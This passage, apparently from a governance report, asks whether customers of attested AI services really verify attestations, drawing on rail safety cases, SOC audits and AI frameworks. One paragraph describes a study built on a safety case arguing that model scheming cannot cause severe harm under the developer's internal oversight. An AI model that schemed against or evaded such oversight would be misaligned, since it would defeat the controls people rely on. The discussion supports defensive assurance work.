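Suppose 200 customers take part and 140 stop because of the failed check. The measured rate is 70%, and the true rate among similar customers is probably between 63% and 76%. But if the supplier has 1,000 customers and the other 800 declined, the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 14% to 94%. Customers who volunteer are probably more careful than those who don't, so the supplier shouldn't assume that the others would do as well.

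Drills also interrupt people's work. If they happen often, staff may start to treat every failed check as a drill, just as people get used to false certificate warnings. The results are sensitive because they identify customers whose software accepts bad evidence. The organiser could tell each customer only their own result and publish only the total. The supplier would still see whose prompts arrived after the invalid attestation, unless the requests went through a relay that hid who sent them.

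### What published guidance asks of customers

Railway engineers have long worked with safety cases that depend on what a customer does, and they call the customer's duties safety-related application conditions. For example, a maker of signalling equipment might argue that its equipment is safe provided the railway inspects it monthly. CENELEC published a new edition of *EN 50129*, the European standard for such equipment, in May 2026.

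Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, requires a project to show that it has fulfilled every condition in the safety cases it relies on, or has passed the condition on in its own safety case (*Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, 2021). The conclusion that the project is safe then holds only "subject to fulfilment" of the conditions it passes on. A project that cites its safety plan as evidence must cite what it has achieved rather than what it intends to do. The regulator also asks for test results showing how equipment reacts to simulated faults, similar to the results a test of a verifier would provide.

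The same approach can work for AI components. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of a component that detects whether a worker is in a certain area. Its maker can claim that its detections are always correct if its inputs don't fail in certain ways. Whoever builds the full system can then look for a matching claim in the safety case for the part that supplies those inputs.

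Barrett and colleagues say frontier AI developers don't yet give their customers safety cases of this kind. They spent 12 weeks studying an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that wants to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work beside people. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that scheming by the model couldn't cause severe harm inside Google. RobotCorp could make little use of it because it relied on oversight by Google's own staff and systems, which customers don't get with the model. Reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean harm above $1 billion, while RobotCorp could tolerate only harm below $10 million.

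The team couldn't justify letting RobotCorp use the model as first planned, so they changed the decision to whether the company should invest in more controls. They recommend that developers supply application conditions with their models, stating what customers must do for the safety claim to hold. If customers must run a verifier, the developer should list that as a condition, and the customer's own safety case should show that it happens.

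Audits of cloud companies already list customers' duties. In a SOC report, an auditor assesses a service company's controls and names the controls that customers are supposed to add, such as managing who has access to their accounts. Wolf & Company's *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls* explains that these customer controls can affect whether the service meets its control objectives, but don't always appear in the contract. The customer has to read the report and document how it deals with each one. Deloitte (2025) includes these controls in a checklist for readers of SOC reports.

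An auditor can therefore give a favourable opinion without finding out whether other parties did their share. For example, in the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) on METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the auditor concluded that METR had designed its controls suitably, provided that they operated effectively and that another company METR relies on applied the controls it was supposed to. The auditor states this condition clearly, but readers need other evidence to know whether that company met it.

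Recent AI security frameworks conflict with the idea that ordinary users should run verifiers. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives users only a few duties: follow the rules for using the system, limit the data they enter and report problems. Under the framework, users rely on developers and providers for security controls. The party that serves the model is responsible for the model's integrity, but in an attested service, the customer's check is supposed to test that same party. A customer organisation could have its governance team run the check, since the framework requires that team to evaluate whether security measures work and whether everyone uses them correctly.

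The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) comes closer to requiring proof. It tells auditors to confirm that an AI customer doesn't rely only on its provider's audits and has an independent assessment at least once a year. It also tells them to look for logs of encryption failures and invalid keys, and for evidence that the customer regularly tests its anomaly detection software. An auditor could reasonably ask to see failed attestations as part of these checks. But the guidelines don't show how many customers would pass.

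The EU's AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If a provider included running the verifier in those instructions, these organisations would have a legal reason to do it, but most customers of a general chatbot would not.

Much AI governance requires documents instead of measured results. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) notes that many rules deliberately require records of risk management, testing and incidents because regulators can't expect absolute proof of safety. This is generally sensible, but a customer could satisfy such a rule with a written policy to verify attestations, even if nobody verifies any. Safety case templates can leave the same gap. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts verification results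 as evidence but doesn't model the process that produced them, so a reviewer still has to ask who ran the check and how often.

Reviewers should also be careful with claims that a technology is ready. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways to govern AI models in use and found that companies already sell the technology for 15. Attested AI services were not among the 15, because in May 2026 none of the four large providers Ansari studied offered attestation through its developer interface. OpenAI has since begun its test. Ansari warns that a high rating means only that the technology is available, and that its readiness depends on whether the company running the model cooperates.

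A safety case should also specify what observations would invalidate it, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends. A company that relies on customers' checks could state that its argument fails if fewer than 90% of customers stop in a drill. It could repeat the drill after each major change to its client program and withdraw the claim if the result fell below 90%.

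### When rare checks can be enough

A supplier could admit that few customers check and still argue that publishing evidence protects them. Few investors inspect a company's accounts, but managers are less likely to falsify accounts that somebody might inspect. Similarly, signed evidence gives experts, competitors and courts a means of proving that an AI company cheated, so the company runs a much greater risk of exposure than if it published nothing. This is a good argument, but each part holds only under certain conditions.

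Deterrence works only if people the supplier can't identify check occasionally and the supplier has more to lose than to gain from cheating. It does little to prevent mistakes, and even less to stop intruders like those who breached Phala and NEAR AI, because they don't care about the supplier's reputation.

Expert scrutiny can't be counted on to catch targeted faults, or to catch any fault before it does harm. A safety case that relies on it should include the experts' names, what they examined and when, and what has changed since.

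Evidence is useful after an incident if somebody other than the supplier has kept a copy, it records the fact in dispute, and a court or regulator can act on it. It is most useful for harms that money can put right.

A supplier that relies on these arguments should replace "customers are protected" with a narrower claim, such as "if we served an untested model to all our customers, outside reviewers would probably discover it within a week". An assessor can test that claim by asking who the outside reviewers are and how quickly they found a planted fault, and then decide whether a week is acceptable. If the fault affects 1,000 customers a day and overcharges each of them by $2, the supplier can refund the week's $14,000. If it exposes 7,000 people's medical records, a refund can't make them private again, so the safety case needs a check that works before the first record leaves the customer's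 computer.
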